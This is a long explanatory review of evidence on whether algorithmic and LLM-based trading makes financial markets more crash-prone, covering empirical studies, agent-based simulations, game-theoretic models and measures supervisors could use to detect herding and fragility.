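Evidence from the currency market shows that correlated trading isn't always destabilising. In *Rise of the Machines* (2014), Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues studied EBS, the main platform on which banks traded euros, dollars and yen. Unlike most exchanges, EBS recorded whether a person or a computer had placed each order. Between 2003 and the end of 2007, the share of trades with a computer on at least one side rose from almost nothing to about 60% for euro-dollar and 80% for euro-yen.

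"Rise of the Machines: Algorithmic Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market" infers how similar computers' strategies were from how rarely computers traded with one another, since two traders who both want to buy euros can't trade with each other. Suppose computers make up 20% of the traders who post offers and 20% of those who accept them. If traders met at random, people would accept offers from people four times as often as from computers (64% of trades against 16%), and so would computers (16% against 4%). Dividing one ratio by the other would then give 1.

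Now suppose that only 2% of trades are between two computers, while the computers' overall shares stay the same. The computers' ratio becomes 18/2 = 9, the humans' ratio becomes 62/18 = 3.4, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.6. In the real data, the result was above 1 on more than 95% of days for each of the three currency pairs. Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge that similar strategies among the human traders would produce the same pattern. They think similar strategies among the computers are the more likely explanation, since early algorithms used only a few strategies.

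One of those strategies made prices more accurate. A trader who converts dollars to euros, euros to yen and yen back to dollars should make no profit. If the three exchange rates are briefly out of line, a fast computer can profit, and its trades bring the rates back into line. Chances to earn at least 0.01% this way existed about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, but only 0.03% of the time in 2007. Using a statistical model, Chaboud and colleagues attribute part of the drop to computer trading. These chances were also rarer when the computers' strategies were more correlated, so computers making the same trade need not do harm if the trade corrects a pricing mistake.

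An earlier draft by Chaboud and colleagues also tested volatility, using 498 trading days in 2006 and 2007. In simple comparisons, volatility was higher when computers traded more, but the computers may have been responding to the volatility. The researchers therefore used the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which can't change from one day to the next in response to prices. The estimated effect of algorithms on volatility was negative but small, and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By this estimate, a typical monthly increase in computer trading would lower annual volatility in the euro-dollar rate from 6.82% to 6.72%.

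The same data cover 16 August 2007, a week after the worst of the quantitative funds' losses, when the yen jumped against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, while human traders bought and sold nearly equal amounts. Many traders had borrowed yen cheaply to invest elsewhere and were rushing to repay the loans. The similarity of the algorithms may have made the move sharper, but algorithmic trading can't fully explain such episodes, because the yen rose about 7% in a day in October 1998, before EBS allowed it.

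### Fast traders help until many shares move together

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that when a single share's price moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average absorbed the imbalance that slower traders created, buying when others rushed to sell and selling when others rushed to buy. The researchers found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the extreme moves. However, when several shares made extreme moves at once, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

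The published conclusion is more cautious than the early one. FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* summarizes the 2014 draft, describing data on Nasdaq trading in 2008 and 2009 and a "positive role" for high-frequency traders in unstable periods. The difference matters for crashes because many shares fall together in a crash.

A trader who buys one falling share can offset the risk by selling something similar, such as a fund that tracks the market. That protection costs much more when the whole market is falling. Losses also add up across the trader's positions, so the trader may reach a loss limit within minutes, as many firms did in the 2010 flash crash.

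Even the result for single shares is in dispute. Moyaert, Brogaard and Riordan (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and Market Stability*, found that fast traders who posted offers built up positions against price jumps, which slowed the jumps. Fast traders who accepted other people's offers traded in the direction of the jump. Their net buying or selling was over three times as large when the price change lasted as when it reversed, which suggests that they were often trading on real information. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010, and found that high-frequency traders made these crashes significantly worse while slower traders did more to help prices recover. The two studies defined extreme moves differently, and fast traders may well make a one-second crash worse but help to end a longer one.

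### Calm averages and bad tails

Automated trading can make most days calmer and the worst day more severe. Suppose a share price typically moves 1% a day, and once in 1,000 trading days it crashes by 5%. Automated traders then reduce the ordinary moves to 0.9% but double the crash to 10%. Volatility over the whole period, measured by the standard deviation, falls from

√[(999 × 1² + 5²) / 1,000] = 1.01% to √[(999 × 0.9² + 10²) / 1,000] = 0.95%.

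A researcher who compared the two averages would correctly report that automation had reduced volatility. An investor who had borrowed heavily might be bankrupt.

A study's sample might not include a crash. If crashes happen at random on one day in 1,000, a sample of 498 days has about a 61% chance (0.999^498) of containing none. Chaboud and colleagues seem well aware of this problem. In the published paper, they conclude that correlated strategies don't appear to harm market quality, "at least not on average".

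The same traders often cause both effects. Market makers keep prices steady on ordinary days, so investors get used to trading easily and take larger positions. Those investors then have more to sell when a shock drives the market makers out, as it did in 2010.

Researchers can learn more about crash risk from rare episodes such as those of 1987 and 2007, but each has several possible causes, and nobody can rerun it without automated trading.

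### People who trade with help from a chatbot

The best real-world evidence on generative AI comes from people who consult it and then place their own orders. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 24% named herding as a concern. The financial website Investing.com published the survey, so the respondents may be more enthusiastic about such tools than most investors.

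ChatGPT outages provide a more reliable test than a survey because investors don't choose when the service fails. A drop in trading during an outage therefore suggests that some of them were relying on it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that outages cut small investors' trading volume by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The study compared five-minute periods with and without an outage, adjusting for recent returns and other differences between companies. Leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements didn't change the result. Singapore Management University reports that a study by its researchers found a larger effect, roughly 10% of average trading volume.

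These figures show that people use ChatGPT to trade, but not that it makes them trade in the same direction, although the title of He's paper attributes herding by small investors to generative AI. An outage that removes 100 buyers and 100 sellers would reduce volume as much as one that removes 200 buyers, so evidence for herding has to come from the balance between purchases and sales.

Other studies compare trading before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that Xiumin Martin and her colleagues found that small investors' trading has since become more like that of large institutions, especially around quarterly earnings calls. The University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes research on companies with long, complex filings, where AI should help readers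 most. After the release, better-informed investors had less of an advantage in these companies' shares, and short-term volatility became steadier.

Small investors who understand company accounts better should make fewer mistakes, and both studies present their results as good news. But trading like institutions also makes small investors less likely to buy when institutions are selling. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' readings of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78, so people who consult different chatbots may still get similar advice. The same research found that models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did.

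Evidence on professional funds is thinner. *Generative AI and Asset Management* proposes a measure of how much investment companies, mainly hedge funds, rely on generative AI. Researchers could combine such a measure with the funds' reported holdings to see whether heavy users increasingly own the same shares. That would be a warning sign, because the funds in 2007 got into trouble through overlapping positions that outsiders could not see.

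### LLM agents trading real money

Some public contests, such as Nof1's Alpha Arena, let LLM agents trade in real markets. Ren and colleagues mention several live arenas that use real or simulated money. Live trading is a fairer test of skill than replaying old prices, because a model may remember what happened next. *Profit Mirage*, cited by Ren and colleagues, found that LLM trading agents' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the test period went beyond the models' training data.

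Contests like these are much less informative about market stability, because a few small accounts have no noticeable effect on prices and can't show what would happen if agents made up a tenth of the market. They could show whether different models buy the same assets at the same time. But organisers usually give the models the same data and instructions to compare them fairly, so the models might trade more alike than customers' agents would.

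There is no good evidence yet on whether LLM agents herd in live markets. The Federal Reserve experiment in which LLMs hardly ever followed the crowd used an artificial market, as did the experiments in which they inflated bubbles, and the outage studies measure people's trading rather than agents'. Agents also hold so little money that they probably have almost no effect on the share prices of large companies, so calm prices in 2026 are very weak evidence that the risk is low.

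Public trading data also don't show which orders come from LLM agents. Chaboud and colleagues could study computer trading in currencies because EBS labelled it. Robinhood customers' agents trade from dedicated accounts, so Robinhood could check whether these accounts buy and sell the same shares on the same days more often than other accounts do. To separate herding from correlated trading, it would also need to know what each agent had read before placing an order.

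## Simulated markets: when does correlated selling become a crash?

Researchers can change one thing at a time in a simulated market, which they can't do in a real crash. In an agent-based model, each simulated trader follows its own rule, and their combined orders determine the price. "Agent" here is an older term for any simulated trader, and most are a few lines of arithmetic, not LLMs.

The builder of a simulated market decides what each kind of trader does, how much money it has and how often it acts, then adds shocks such as bad news or a large seller. The builder also chooses a rule for setting the price. The simplest is an impact rule, which moves the price by a given amount for each share of imbalance between buying and selling. The alternative is market clearing, in which the computer searches for the price at which traders want to hold exactly the number of shares that exist.

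Researchers check these models against patterns in real prices, such as the clustering of turbulent days and the high frequency of extreme moves. Many models can reproduce these patterns, so a match is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses about crashes, and notes that studies of many agents moving a market together are still lacking.

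### Why a calm market can lose its fundamentalists

In *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, Brock and Hommes (1998) also used their switching model to show how a calm market can become unstable. Suppose researching an asset's fundamental value costs money and following the trend is free. When the price equals the fundamental value, both rules earn the same from trading, so fundamentalists are worse off by the cost of their research, and some of them stop researching.

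Here is a simplified version for the asset worth 60, with 5% interest. Fundamentalists expect any gap between the price and 60 to disappear. Trend-followers expect it to be 1.2 times its last size. If n is the share of trend-followers, then

next gap = (1.2 × n / 1.05) × last gap.

The gap grows if more than 87.5% of traders follow the trend and shrinks if fewer do. At 75% it shrinks by 14% a period, and at 90% it grows by about 3%.

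The switching formula determines which side of that line the market is on. When the price is 60 and the research costs 1, the share of trend-followers is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), where β is how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. With β = 1 the share is 73%, and a small disturbance dies out. With β = 2 traders are better at picking the more profitable rule, which raises the share to 88% and makes the market unstable, so a small disturbance grows.

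Once the price is far from 60, forecasting a return to value can become profitable again, and the fundamentalists come back. The market then alternates irregularly between the two phases. In *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Hommes calls these patterns "rational routes to randomness". LLM agents might switch faster than people, since reconsidering a strategy takes them almost no effort.

### Strategies as competing species

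In that model, traders move between strategies, but money can move between them too. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) treats each strategy as a species and the wealth invested in it as its population size.

Scholl and colleagues simulate a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy when the stock looks cheap relative to its dividends, and can borrow heavily to do so. Trend-followers buy after rises, and noise traders trade mostly at random. The simulation computes the market-clearing price each day instead of using an impact rule, because such a rule hides how much a strategy's profit depends on the amount of money already invested in it. Each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks with its returns.

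When noise traders hold about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend-followers 23%, all three strategies earn about 2% a year and nobody has a reason to switch. The market rarely stays at this balance, because luck moves wealth between the strategies for decades. Prices become volatile when trend-followers are rich and value investors are poor. Over 200 simulated years, the wealth of the three strategies explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend-followers still had plenty.

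As wealth shifted, volatility stayed low and flat over most combinations, then jumped at a sharp boundary. If real markets work this way, the share of money that follows trends could grow for years with no visible effect.

Competition is also slow to correct the problem. If one strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than another's, an investor needs about (2/0.1)² = 400 years of returns to be confident of the difference at two standard deviations. When Scholl and colleagues tripled how strongly investment flows responded to recent profits, the market didn't settle any faster.

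Scholl and colleagues call this a toy model, and it contains no AI. Its implications for LLM agents depend on which strategy they resemble. If they mostly extrapolate, as many did in the bubble experiments, they add to the wealth invested in trend-following. Agents that trade on value help, but *Market force, ecology and evolution*, Farmer's earlier paper on the same idea, found that value investing doesn't necessarily make prices track value. It also found that combining value investing with trend-following can produce booms and busts.

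### How a fall feeds itself

Shifts in wealth can take years to make a market fragile. The crash itself needs sellers who respond to the fall. Suppose bad news lowers prices by d, and automated rules then sell enough to lower them by a further κ × d. That second fall triggers more selling, which lowers prices by κ² × d, and so on. The total is

d × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = d / (1 − κ).

κ is the loop gain, the share of a price fall that automatic selling reproduces in the next round. With κ = 0.2, an initial 4% fall grows to 5%. With κ = 0.5 it grows to 8%, and with κ = 0.8 it grows to 20%. At 1 or above, the sum of the successive falls has no limit, and the price falls until the sellers run out of shares or other buyers arrive.

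Kohli breaks the loop gain into parts. If every agent follows the same selling rule, it is roughly

κ = agentic share × percentage of holdings sold per 1% fall × price impact.

In 1987, portfolio insurers followed a formula that meant selling about 2% of a portfolio for each 1% fall in prices. If agents with that rule hold 10% of a market, and selling 1% of the market's value lowers prices by 1%, the loop gain κ is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. If liquidity dries up and the same sale moves prices four times as far, κ rises to 0.8, and the total fall after the same initial drop is also four times as large. At that level of liquidity, κ would reach 1 if the agents held 12.5% of the market.

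Falling prices also reduce the value of the agents' holdings, so the formula must count only what the agents sell. For example, a fund of 100 that must not fall below 80 might keep three times the difference, 60, in shares. After a 10% fall in share prices, the shares are worth 54 and the fund 94. The difference is now 14, so the target is 42. The fund's shareholding falls by 18, from 60 to 42, but 6 of that comes from the lower price, so the fund sells only 12 worth of shares.

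The result depends heavily on how price impact grows with the size of the sale. In the example, selling twice as much moved the price twice as far. Studies of large orders often find something closer to a square-root law, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Suppose a 10% fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by another 8%. With proportional impact, the total fall is 50%. With square-root impact, the total fall x satisfies

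x = 10 + 8 × √(x / 10),

which gives about 22%. If the first round of selling instead adds 12%, a proportional cascade never stops, while a square-root one ends at about 31%. Anyone who assumes the square-root law has therefore ruled out an unlimited cascade, unless liquidity itself disappears.

### Millions of clients, a few risk rules

Kohli's simulation covers AI advisers that manage portfolios for ordinary investors. In a typical run, about 3,000 advisers hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies for their clients. The advisers follow formulas, and Kohli sets the correlation between their opinions based on measurements of real models. The simulation draws its background returns from real trading days between 1990 and 2022, in blocks averaging 20 days to preserve the patterns of crashes and calm periods.

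An adviser updates its opinion of each share only when the client starts a conversation, which happens on about one day in ten, and more often after big market moves. The risk checks run every day without the client. Half the clients have a volatility target, which cuts their holdings when recent price swings get too large. Three in ten have a rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss. The advisers send their orders at once, and prices respond to the square root of the orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed.

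Kohli measures how far the advisers' own trading pushes the market down over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. That fall was 0.62% when advisers held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The advisers barely affected ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

These tail losses rise steadily but more slowly than the agentic share, mostly because of the assumed impact rule. Doubling the share raised the tail loss by about 38%, close to the 41% that square-root scaling would give. When Kohli assumed proportional impact and gave every client a risk rule, the tail loss rose from 308 basis points at a 5% share to 1,052 at 20%.

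The size of the effect is also uncertain. Kohli reports 141 basis points for a 5% share in one experiment and 195 in another that appears to use the same settings but different random runs. The model uses real background returns, so the close match between its ordinary volatility and the real market's is not evidence that the advisers behave realistically.

Kohli tested whether constant monitoring matters by comparing the AI advisers with an older kind of robo-adviser with identical opinions. The robo-adviser reviews each client once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days, and ignores small departures from the target portfolio. The AI advisers' tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true ratio could be close to 1 or well above 2.

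### Selling one share or selling everything

Similar opinions among advisers did not cause the market-wide falls in this model. An adviser that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared opinions push some prices down and others up. When Kohli made the advisers act more strongly on their opinions, extreme moves in single shares grew from 390 to 485 basis points, but the whole market's tail loss hardly changed (195 and 186).

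Risk rules make advisers sell some of every holding at once. When the whole market becomes turbulent, a volatility target cuts all holdings, regardless of which shares look overpriced, and does so for half the clients within days of one another. Correlated opinions can therefore crash a single share, but a market-wide crash needs many traders to move into cash together.

The advisers reacted much less to one another's selling than the loop formula might suggest. Even with proportional impact and a risk rule for every client, Kohli estimates a loop gain of only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage came from the first round, when many advisers responded to the same turbulence. But the estimate averages all days, based on how advisers trade after the previous day's return. The gain could be much higher during a crash, because price impact in the model rises with volatility.

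### Replaying seven falls with AI advisers added

Kohli also replayed the actual daily returns of seven bad periods and added the advisers. The table gives the largest fall in an average of the 20 shares, then how many percentage points the advisers added to it.

| Period | Fall without AI advisers | Added by a 5% share | Added by a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
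| 2000–01 technology bust | 26.3% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The 2020 crash stands out. With a 10% share, the advisers deepened the fall by 858 basis points, from 39.7% to about 48%. Prices fell so fast that many clients' risk rules triggered within a few days, when liquidity was thinnest.

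The 2008 crisis unfolded over many months. The advisers sold early and at one point lowered prices by about 6%, but they bought back as volatility subsided, before the market reached its lowest point. The final fall was slightly smaller than it was without them. Their effect in 2018 and 2022 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The replays share the model's main weakness. In 2020, doubling the advisers' share raised their effect by 41%, almost exactly as a square-root rule predicts. Other investors also can't react to the extra selling, though in reality some would have bought at the lower prices and others would have left the market. The historical prices already reflect selling by funds with volatility targets, and the simulation adds more of the same kind of selling.

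Changes in liquidity matter most. In one variation, Kohli let price impact grow with market turbulence, up to twice its usual level, and the tail loss at a 5% share reached 247 basis points. When the limit was three times the usual level, one of the three simulated economies collapsed, and the advisers' effect on prices grew without bound. The square-root rule had prevented runaway cascades only while enough buyers stayed.

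A threefold deterioration in liquidity is realistic. In *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, Aldridge (2026) estimated the effective gap between buying and selling prices for US shares from 2016 to 2025, which rose from 0.90% to 2.52% in the pandemic crisis. That gap differs from price impact, but both tend to increase when buyers withdraw. Aldridge also derives that losses from similar strategies grow with the square of their number. Doubling the number of sellers doubles both the fall in price and the number who sell at the lower price.

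### Four hundred LLM traders in one stock

Wang and Saxena built a much faster market and based its agents on real LLM decisions. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash various market situations, each with recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and asked for one order. Luna never traded when a situation contained no news. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the holding was 3% below its purchase price. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

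The simulated market runs for an hour in one-second steps and has one stock, worth $100. Every agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, at a different moment from the others. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. Value traders buy below $100 and sell above it, and price impact rises up to fivefold when the price is volatile.

Wang and Saxena then had an outside trader sell either 120,000 shares over ten minutes or 220,000 over five. The table shows the average price drop.

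| Agents' model | Smaller sale, 400 agents | Larger sale, 400 agents | Larger sale, 800 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% | 23.7% |

The larger sale imitates the 2010 flash crash, and adding 400 DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the depth of the crash. The agents could also turn the smaller, ordinary sale into a crash. With 300 of them, the price fell by at least 5% in 94% of runs. The agents never saw one another's orders. Each responded to the falling price and its own growing loss, and its selling made both worse for the others.

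The 400 agents each hold $30,000 of the same stock. Their combined $12 million is over half the size of the larger sale, and matching it would take about 7,000 average agentic accounts at Robinhood, all invested in that one company. The market is also thin. An outside sale of $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, so the result applies more to smaller companies than to Apple.

Unlike the agents that Ross and colleagues simulated, which pushed the price towards the stock's value, Wang and Saxena's agents received no estimate of what the stock was worth. They saw only prices and their own position, so a falling price looked like a reason to cut losses. LLM agents on a real exchange would be somewhere in between, with plenty of information about a company but no reliable estimate of its value.

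### The speed of selling and the supply of buyers

A short calculation explains most of the depth of Wang and Saxena's crashes. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. The price therefore stops falling roughly when their buying matches everyone else's selling:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

The larger sale is 733 shares a second, which gives a fall of $9.2, the same as in the simulation without agents. If 400 agents all sell 300 shares within four minutes, they add 500 shares a second, and the fall grows to $15.4, compared with $17.3 in the simulation. The rise in price impact during the crash probably accounts for much of the difference, since the fall was only 13.4% when Wang and Saxena switched that feature off.

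They also changed one assumption at a time in the larger sale, using 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Change | Fall without agents | Fall with agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes, each at its own pace | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
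| Half the price impact per share | 9.3% | 15.7% |
| Twice the price impact per share | 9.2% | 19.4% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |

Decision speed matters a great deal. Agents that decide every minute can sell the same 120,000 shares at 2,000 a second. A faster model isn't safer here, because it helps each agent sell earlier and leaves buyers less time to absorb the shares. Splitting a sale gives buyers more time.

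The price impact per share matters much less. A higher impact makes the price reach its low sooner, but the value traders determine how low it goes. In Kohli's model, by contrast, raising the overall strength of price impact from 0.5 to 1.5 times its baseline raised the tail loss from 93 to 309 basis points. That model has no separate value traders who would respond to the agents' selling, so its impact rule represents all other investors.

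Using the loop formula backwards gives a rough comparison between the two models. If 9.2% became 17.3%, the equivalent loop gain is 1 − 9.2/17.3 = 0.47, and for 800 DeepSeek agents it is 0.61. Kohli's estimate was 0.06. These results differ greatly but don't contradict each other, because Wang and Saxena's agents all own the same thinly traded stock and can sell all of it within minutes, while Kohli's advisers hold a small part of a large, diversified market and mostly respond over days. Neither model describes a normal day, or every kind of crash. Gains of 1 or more are also possible in Wang and Saxena's market, where the price usually fell by more than half when agents had automatic orders to sell after a 3% loss.

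Both models are probably too optimistic about buyers. In Wang and Saxena's market, the value traders know for certain that the stock is worth $100 and keep buying however far it falls, whereas real value traders withdrew in 2010. The simulated agents' decisions also rest on only nine answers for each combination of price change and position. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3% fall varied between 15.8% and 18.1%, a small range compared with the effect of speed or the number of value traders.

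### When traders sell because others might

None of these simulated agents considers what the others will do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study investors who do. They choose whether to run or stay, much as depositors do when they are unsure whether a bank is safe.

Suppose 1,000 investors hold an asset, and the market breaks if more than 40% of them sell at the same time. Anyone who sells now gets 0. Anyone who stays gains 2 if the market holds and loses 8 if it breaks, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of a break is below 20%.

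Suppose 1,000 investors hear a false rumour, each has a 30% chance of believing it and selling, and the market breaks if more than 400 sell. If they judge the rumour independently, about 300 sell, and the chance that more than 400 do is practically zero. If they all use the same model and data and reach the same judgement, the market breaks 30% of the time, even though each investor is no more likely to believe the rumour.

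Expectations about what others will do make this worse. An investor who knows the rumour is false should still sell if the chance that the others will break the market is above 20%. A slow investor might wait a day to see what happens, but waiting is dangerous if the others can sell within seconds. Shared information can also help, because if every agent recognises the rumour as false and expects the others to do the same, none has a reason to sell.

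Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI amplifies the financial system's existing weaknesses, which are debt, scarce liquidity and a lack of transparency. In their model, crises become faster and more severe. The model adds a possibility that the simulations leave out, which is that better reasoning about other traders could cause a run that simple rules would not. The result is theoretical and gives no estimate of how often such runs would happen or how severe they would be.

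### Agents that notice the same things

Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, suggest that agents could look diverse until a crisis. In their model, an agent turns market data into a set of features, then weighs those features to make a forecast. Agents that share features but weigh them differently can make different forecasts on most days.

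Suppose two agents look only at the recent price trend and the tone of the news. One gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the other 0.2 and 0.8. On an ordinary day the trend scores +1 and the news −1, so the first agent forecasts +0.6, the second forecasts −0.6, and they trade with each other. In a crisis both features score −5, so both agents forecast −5. An agent that also looked at the company's assets might have seen a bargain.

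This problem can grow unnoticed while markets are quiet. An agent in Qiu and Han's model decides how much to hold by dividing its expected return by the variance of recent prices. If volatility halves, the variance falls by three quarters and the agent's target holding roughly quadruples, ignoring trading costs. When volatility returns to normal, the target falls by three quarters, and agents with shared features would try to sell at about the same time.

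Qiu and Han expect tail risk to rise sharply once agents' features become similar enough, well before they are identical. They treat this threshold as established in their conclusion, but the draft reports no simulation results, only the design of experiments to test it. The most useful of these would compare how two groups of agents respond to large shocks. Forecasts would differ by the same amount in both groups during calm periods, but only one group would share its features.

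Their market contains only one risky asset, so an agent that turns pessimistic about it can only sell and hold less risk. In Kohli's market of 20 shares, the agent can buy other shares instead, and similar opinions mostly cancel out across the market. Testing the threshold in a market with many assets would show whether shared features make agents sell everything in a crisis or only the same few shares.

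## What supervisors can measure before a crash

In Kohli's simulation, AI advisers with 15% of the market barely changed ordinary volatility but made the worst five-day falls much deeper, so a calm market doesn't prove that agents are harmless. To detect this risk before a crash, a supervisor would need to know which models the agents use, how alike their decisions are, or what they buy and sell.

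### Counting model providers

Market shares are the easiest data to get, because research firms publish them. A supervisor can use them to measure how concentrated the market for models is.

Concentration among model providers indicates how far one provider's failure could spread. Kohli simulated a five-day error that made a single provider's models too pessimistic. The error lowered prices by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. When the same error affected every provider's models, prices fell by 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of the providers' market shares.

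Market shares don't show whether apps with different names run on the same model, or how many trades a popular chatbot places. They also don't cover customers' instructions, such as loss limits, which can make agents on different models sell together.

### Comparing models' answers

A supervisor could also give every popular model the same trading scenarios and correlate the answers, as Ross and colleagues did. This needs no data from financial firms, and it can reveal errors that models from different companies share. The supervisor would need to run each scenario many times, because Ren and colleagues report that the strongest models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

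The models in such a test lack the holdings, loss limits and memories of past trades that customers' agents have. Two agents running on the same model may trade with each other because one customer wants steady income and the other follows trends. Similar answers in the test are therefore only weak evidence that agents will place similar orders.

### Comparing actual orders

Order records avoid this problem, but a supervisor needs to know which orders came from agents. A broker may know this for its own customers, while nobody knows it for the whole market.

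With that information, estimating the effective number of independent traders would take little work. Kohli puts each account's net order on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1, and adds up the orders of all N accounts each day. If S is the daily sum, then

effective number = N² / average of S².

With 10,000 independent accounts, S is typically about 100, so the effective number is 10,000. If all the accounts trade identically, S is typically 10,000 and the effective number is 1.

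This calculation can't distinguish herding from correlated trading, because both produce the same sums. The common scale also gives a small account as much weight as a large fund. An average over quiet months may also miss agents that disagree on ordinary days but agree in a crisis, as in Qiu and Han's model.

Aldridge proposes a check that needs only one trader's orders and the prices. If a trader tends to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, the covariance between its trades and price changes is positive, which means the trader uses up liquidity. A negative covariance means the trader supplies liquidity. A supervisor could use this to find out whether agents as a group depend on other traders to take the opposite side. But a market maker that supplies liquidity all year and withdraws on the worst day would still count as a supplier.

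### The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure

Economists have a standard measure of herding, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in a 1992 study of US pension funds. For one share over one period, it is

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − A.

Here B is the number of traders who bought the share and S is the number who sold it. p is the proportion of buyers across all shares in that period. A is the average gap expected if every trader independently bought with probability p.

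Suppose ten agents trade a stock, eight of them buy it, and half of all trades across the market are purchases. The gap between the agents' buying rate and the market's is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the gap would have averaged 0.123, so the herding measure H is 0.3 − 0.123 = 0.177, or 17.7%. If 80 of 100 agents bought, chance would account for only 0.04 of the gap and H would be 26%.

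The correction for chance matters a great deal in small groups. With six traders, chance alone produces an average gap of 16 percentage points.

The table shows two invented weeks in a market with four shares and ten agents trading each one.

| | Buyers of A | Buyers of B | Buyers of C | Buyers of D | Buyers overall (p) | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
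| Crash week | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% | −9.7% |

In the ordinary week, the agents crowd into share A and out of share D. The measure averages 2.7%, which happens to match the figure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny found for the pension funds and took as a sign of little herding. In the crash week, 80% of agents sell every share, yet the measure falls below zero. It compares each share with the market average, so it cancels out selling that affects all shares equally.

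The measure therefore helps find crowds in single shares but is nearly useless for detecting a general rush into cash. A supervisor should also watch p, which fell from 50% to 20% in this example. Both figures are based on the number of traders, not the amount of money traded, and depend on the length of the period. For example, weekly data may not show agents that all sell at 10 a.m. and buy back at 3 p.m.

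### Kohli's fragility index

Kohli's index starts from the agents' combined net order, q, as a share of the market's daily trading volume. It is

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √sd(q) / (1 − κ).

The standard deviation of q, sd(q), is the typical size of the agents' daily imbalance. The square root comes from the square-root law of price impact. σ is the daily volatility of a public share index. Y, which brokers already estimate from their own trades, converts the imbalance into a price change. The factor of 10,000 expresses the result in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

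κ is the loop gain, which Kohli estimates by multiplying two slopes. One is how much prices fall on days when agents sell, and the other is how much agents sell on the day after a fall. If agents sell 2% of daily volume after a 1% fall, and selling 10% of daily volume lowers prices by 1%, the original fall leads to another 0.2% and κ is 0.2.

Suppose Y is 1, daily volatility is 1.2%, κ is 0.2, and the agents' typical imbalance is 4% of daily volume. The numerator is 10,000 × 0.012 × √0.04 = 24, and dividing by 1 − 0.2 gives an index of 30. If κ were 0.8, the index would be 120.

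To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies for five years each. The economies differed in the agents' share of the market, the number of model providers, the risk rules and much else. He calculated every candidate measure from the first half of each run and used it to forecast the tail loss in the second half. He fitted the forecasting formula on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80.

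| Measure | Variation in tail losses explained | Average error (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% | 39 |
| Fragility index without κ | 56% | 39 |
| Size of agents' imbalances, sd(q) | 35% | 49 |
| Agentic share | 23% | 51 |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% | 55 |
| Correlation of agents' orders | 1% | 60 |
| Concentration of model providers | −1% | 59 |

A negative figure means the forecast was slightly worse than guessing the average. The correlation of orders probably predicted poorly because it ignores order size, and small accounts that trade alike can't move the market much.

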